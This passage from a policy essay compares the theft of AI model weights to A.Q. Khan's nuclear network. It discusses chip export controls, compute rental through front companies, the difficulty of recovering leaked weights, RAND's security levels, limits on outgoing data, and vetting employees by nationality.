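How much export controls on chips help depends on what the thief wants to do with the model. They can't reliably stop someone from getting the 16 chips needed to run one copy, which cost less than a million dollars and fit in a van. One copy might be enough to search a rival's software for weaknesses. Running 10,000 copies to speed up a country's research would take about 160,000 chips, and an order of that size is much harder to hide. Controls can therefore limit how many copies of a stolen model a thief runs,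 but they can do little to prevent its use altogether.

Traders who resell chips through third countries could play the part that Slebos and B.S.A. Tahir played for Khan. American prosecutors have charged people with using false papers to send restricted chips to China through Malaysia and other countries. Customs officers should find an AI chip easier to recognise than the aluminium casings from SCOPE's factory, because it can't be passed off as equipment for a textile mill. But many ordinary data centres need AI chips, so lying about the customer can work as well as it did for Khan's suppliers.

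The thief could also rent chips through a front company in a country that may legally import them, in which case no hardware would have to cross a border. The rental company would see that the customer was running a large model, but might have no way of knowing that the model was stolen. Checking customers' identities would help with large rentals, but hardly with small ones. A state would have a reason to avoid renting, because it would be putting the stolen weights on someone else's computers.

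Hardware controls slowed Pakistan because it had a well-placed spy but little industry. The states best able to steal weights today tend to have plenty of chips already. Chip controls would do more against a poorer government or a criminal group that bought the weights from the original thief.

### Selling weights and getting them back

Khan's network made most of its money from equipment. It gave Iran the P-2 drawings as compensation for bad parts, while Libya paid up to $100 million for a plant. Customers had to return for components and advice, so the network could sell the same designs several times.

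Stolen weights are less likely than centrifuge designs to support a decades-long business like Khan's, because the file is nearly the whole product. The first buyer could use it without further help and sell copies more cheaply. A state that stole weights for its own advantage would have even less reason to offer them to others. The greater danger is a single sale or leak that makes the model available to everyone.

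Recovering stolen model weights would be close to impossible. The Swiss government burned the Tinners' files and then found another set in its own archive. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to take the files down, but copies kept circulating. The damage was small because Meta had already shared the weights with outsiders and released later models openly. The weights of a model that could help people build weapons would be just as hard to recover.

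### Whether a company can keep a state out

RAND's 2024 report set out five levels of security for weights, each based on the attackers it should stop:

- Level 1: amateurs
- Level 2: professional hackers looking for easy targets
- Level 3: criminal gangs and insiders
- Level 4: routine operations by the most capable states
- Level 5: those states' highest-priority operations.

According to *Certified Safe*'s summary, the report found that security at AI companies was inadequate at the time and that even heavy spending might not have stopped the best-resourced states. Companies have since added protections, but in early 2025 Brundage still thought their gradual improvements would not be enough.

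Khan would rank fairly low on this scale. He was one employee with a writing pad, and Pakistan had apparently not sent him. To stop him, FDO needed only to follow existing rules. His case is therefore good evidence that basic precautions are worth taking, but little evidence of whether a company could withstand a determined state.

There are several good arguments for doubting that security can keep states from stealing model weights. An attacker can try many routes and needs to succeed only once. The computer attack on Natanz reportedly cost about a billion dollars, and a state might well spend that much to steal a model that cost more to train. Strict security also slows research, since fewer people can work on each problem. Brundage accepts that a company with rivals a few months behind could not tolerate losing half its speed, and that researchers annoyed by the rules might leave for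 a competitor. Some doubters conclude that countries will have to rely on threatening one another instead.

Brundage argues that protecting the weights is worth trying because almost nobody needs the file itself. Customers and most researchers need only the model's answers, so a company could keep the file inside a data centre, require several people to approve any transfer, and put equipment on the cables that lets only certain kinds of data through. He compares the weights to the secret keys that protect internet traffic. Billions of people depend on those keys every day, though their owners keep them locked away.

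Limiting outgoing data can slow the theft of a model. If a data centre let out only 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 200 days to remove a 2-terabyte model. But a popular service that sends a billion 2-kilobyte answers a day already sends out 2 terabytes, so it would have to inspect its outgoing data as well as measure it. The limit works much better for a model that the company has not yet released, which is also the one a rival would most like to have.

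The hardware for this is not ready, or was not until recently. Brundage wrote that chips able to keep weights encrypted during use did not yet work at the scale of a full commercial model. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research for *AI Security Priorities*. Their list of the ten most important tasks still includes both this technology and a tamper-proof module for storing weights. Several authors work for or own companies that could profit from the recommendations, although RAND had independent reviewers check the paper for bias.

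The experts' top-ranked task was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems, so they evidently did not expect security measures alone to be enough. Khan's history is a discouraging precedent for deterrence. The United States cut aid to Pakistan over enrichment in 1979, then restored it when it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. A government that threatened to punish the theft of weights might also decide that another goal mattered more.

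The case better supports the second task, sharing information about threats and incidents. In 1975 apparently nobody in the Dutch government connected Pakistan's request for inverters with the security concerns about Khan. Sharing such information also costs little compared with redesigning a data centre.

Probably no company can currently afford to make its weights safe from every state. But it only needs to make stealing a model cost more than training one, which is the standard Brundage proposes. That standard rises as models become more expensive to train, so security has to keep improving. Governments have reason to pay for part of this security, since a theft could harm many people besides the company's shareholders.

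### Vetting by nationality

Khan's case seems to support screening employees by citizenship. Britain and West Germany could have refused him because he was Pakistani, while a check of his character in 1972 would probably have found nothing. Ding is a Chinese citizen, and Alfozan, if the charges are true, was helping people from his own country. A citizenship rule is also simple to apply, and a foreign government can pressure an employee through relatives at home.

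But the rule would have caught few of the others who helped Khan, because a company that trusted its own country's citizens would have trusted them too. Slebos was Dutch, the Tinners were Swiss, and Gotthard Lerch and Gerhard Wisser were German. They worked for money or out of friendship.

Excluding foreign staff would also harm an AI company far more than it would have harmed FDO, which could easily have found another metallurgist. Brundage says that requiring security clearances for everyone at the leading American companies would not work because so many essential employees are not citizens. Excluding them could destroy the lead that the rule was meant to protect, and some would take their knowledge to a rival country, as the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen did. He lost his American security clearance in 1950, left for China in 1955 and went on to lead its missile programme.

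Suppose a company has 3,000 employees, 1,000 of them foreign citizens, and that three employees are spies, two of them foreign. Barring all foreign citizens would exclude a third of the staff and still leave one spy. If the company instead let only 30 employees handle the weights, and the spies were no more likely than anyone else to be among them, there would be about a 97% chance that none of the three had access. Real spies would try to get those jobs, so the actual chance would be lower, but the company would have only 30 people to check thoroughly.

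For those few people, citizenship could reasonably be one factor among several, especially if a foreign government could threaten their families. Gekker and colleagues' priorities include vetting designed for access to sensitive AI systems. Companies would need to repeat these checks, because employees' loyalties and opportunities change. Khan offered himself to Pakistan more than two years after FDO hired him, and Ding began copying files in his third year at Google, while another company was courting him. An undisclosed job offer or start-up is a more useful warning sign than citizenship, and a company can ask employees about both without excluding a third of its researchers.
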